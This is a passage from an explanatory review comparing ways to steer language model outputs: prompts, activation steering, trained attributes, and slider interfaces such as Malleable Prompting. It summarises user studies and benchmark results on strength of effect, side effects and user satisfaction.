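
### Side effects compared

AxBench checks only whether a steered answer is still relevant and fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, from October 2026, compares 23 methods on the same 500 concepts and two Gemma models, and adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B on 50 of the concepts. Gains and losses are relative to the unsteered model, on a scale from 0 to 2.

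| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share of overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR is a newer form of activation steering designed to mimic the effect of a prompt. It learns a vector for every layer and adjusts the strength from token to token. It beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, so AxBench's original ranking is out of date. But its answers were much less relevant than those from prompting, and on both models tested, any activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt also had larger side effects overall.

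The overall figure gives equal weight to 11 measures, from fluency to mathematics. Someone who wants a strong effect and never asks about mathematics might reasonably choose A-PSR. Activation steering also has an adjustable strength, unlike the prompts in the test.

The first two rows both use prompts. Instructions that a model wrote separately for each concept had a stronger effect than a fixed template and cut the loss of relevance by almost two-thirds. A poorly worded prompt can therefore make prompting look worse than it is, and a comparison that tests only one wording may be weak evidence about the method.

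These tests measure losses of ability and safety, so they also don't show that prompts have few side effects on style. Chang and colleagues found that a request to change one property of a text often changes others, but none of these studies tested both prompts and vectors for this effect.

### Three ways to set a slider

All of these results come from automatic measures. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, asked 14 people in the US and Canada to use four chatbots based on Gemma 2 9B. Half of the participants used language models daily. Each person did a different task with each chatbot:

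- choosing a gift for a friend who likes jewellery (budget or luxury)
- planning a holiday in Paris (touristy or hipster)
- finding a restaurant for a date in San Francisco (Asian or American)
- picking recipes to prepare in advance (for children or adults)

Before starting, participants rated where they stood on each of these scales. They then talked to each chatbot until they were satisfied or five minutes had passed. The baseline chatbot responded only to their messages. The other three also used a steering vector, whose strength could range from −100 to 100. One let the user set the strength with a slider. Another set it in advance by asking the user to choose one answer from each of two or three pairs. The last estimated it from how dissatisfied the user's messages sounded.

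| Chatbot | Correlation between its answers and the stated preference | Average error in the strength | Strength in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 0.03 | – | – |
| Slider | 0.46 | 27.8 | 86% |
| Choices between pairs | 0.59 | 41.4 | 86% |
| Learning from messages | 0.14 | 50.1 | 57% |

The slider and the choices between pairs seem to have done much better than messages alone. However, the strength set by the choices had almost no correlation (0.04) with what that chatbot recommended, so the vector can't easily explain why its answers fitted people best. Some participants' requests went against the setting. One man's choices indicated a strong preference for budget gifts, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer options. With so few people, chance may also have played a part.

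The baseline was also at a disadvantage because participants always used it first, when they had the least practice, and were not required to tell it their preference. One participant said that asking it more leading questions felt like "too much effort". The study therefore shows what happens when people type whatever occurs to them. A well-written prompt may achieve more.

Despite its better alignment, people rated the slider about the same as the baseline for satisfaction, control and likelihood of future use. Only the chatbot that used choices between pairs scored significantly higher than the baseline, on satisfaction and on whether people expected it to remember their preferences.

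Bo and colleagues also compared the baseline with each person's favourite chatbot. Six people preferred the slider, five the learning chatbot and three the one with choices. The favourites got clearly higher ratings than the baseline. But the highest of several ratings will usually beat a single one even if people rate at random, so this comparison overstates the benefit of steering.

In interviews, some people liked moving a slider and seeing an immediate response, while another preferred to "just dump my thoughts" into a message. One ignored the percentages the learning chatbot displayed. Many said their preferences during a task differed from what they had stated beforehand, which also makes the correlations harder to interpret.

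### Turning a phrase into a slider

Bo and colleagues had to choose the four scales and make a vector for each. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, let users turn phrases from their own prompts into controls. Their system, Malleable Prompting, replaces "3 paragraphs" with a counter and an audience with a menu, both of which simply change the prompt's text. A word such as "funny" becomes a slider that adjusts the probability of each token:

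$$\log p_\lambda(\text{token}) = \log p_0(\text{token}) + \lambda\,[\log p_1(\text{token}) - \log p_0(\text{token})]$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the token's probabilities with and without the phrase in the prompt, and λ is the slider's value, from 0 to 3. At 0 the phrase has no effect, and at 1 it works as in an ordinary prompt. If "funny" doubles a token's probability, setting the slider to 2 quadruples it, before the software rescales all the probabilities. Drift uses a similar formula, but with attributes from a fixed list.

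Ruth could turn "briefly" into a slider without any training. Her preference would then have a variable for its strength, which an ordinary prompt lacks.

Twelve people aged 24 to 37, all daily users of language models, compared Malleable Prompting with an ordinary chat interface. Both used Qwen3 8B. With each one, participants had 15 minutes to reproduce three versions of a text, either an email or an explanation, using only prompts and controls. Each version had four target preferences, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Two raters, who didn't know which interface had produced a text, checked how many of the four it met. Texts met an average of 3.61 targets with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat.

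Participants' own ratings differed more. On a seven-point scale, they rated control at 6.25 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with chat, and transparency at 6.17 and 3.08. But they didn't rate Malleable Prompting significantly higher for conveying what they wanted.

It's unclear how much of this came from the sliders. The system also suggested preferences, highlighted the words each control had affected and kept a map of earlier versions, none of which the chat interface did. The target texts varied in tone, audience, format and length, the same categories Zhang and colleagues used to design the controls.

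Participants then spent 15 minutes on their own writing, such as essays, blog posts and poems. Over the two parts of the study they created 530 controls. Just over half were sliders, which accounted for 86% of all adjustments. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the system for writing in which style matters, but eight said ordinary prompts were often better for simple tasks. Sliders also took some trial and error, and one participant had to try the maximum setting before understanding the values in between.

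A separate test compared the sliders with numbers in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". Zhang and colleagues used 100 writing requests and had GPT-5 mini rate how strongly each property came across, from 1 to 7. Each step up raised the rating by 0.61 points with the sliders and 0.32 with the numbers, compared with 1 point for perfect control. GPT-5 mini's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters, and a stronger model than Qwen3 8B might follow the numbers better.

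### The approaches side by side

There are far fewer direct tests of the other two approaches, trained attributes and attribute words in prompts. In Castillo and colleagues' test, a sentence did better than a list of numbered attributes. Yu and colleagues didn't compare EXACT's attribute words with a written instruction.

In the table, a dagger (†) marks entries based on separate studies or on how a method works, because none of the direct comparisons covered that point. Set-up effort and access follow from how the methods work, so they don't need a direct comparison.

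| Approach | Set-up cost | Wishes it can express | Fine control | Side effects | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a sentence, plus trial and error | anything the user can put into words, including exact wording | weak with words or numbers alone; better with sliders that adjust token probabilities | smaller than those of activation steering at high strength; effects on other styles not compared | any chat model; sliders need its token probabilities |
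| Trained attributes | ratings or labels, and a training run | only attributes in the training data; less effective than a sentence in one test | numbers with a learned meaning† | attributes that go together in the data tend to change together† | a model trained this way |
| Attribute words in the prompt | a word list, and past choices to select from | only what the listed words can convey† | none, because the words carry no strength† | a word can change other traits too† | any chat model; selecting the words needs token probabilities |
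| Activation steering | usually a hundred or more example texts per trait, plus tuning | general aims and common styles; poor at exact wording and at several traits together | adjustable strength, but the text gets worse at high settings | larger than a good prompt's whenever it expresses a concept more strongly | the model's activations |
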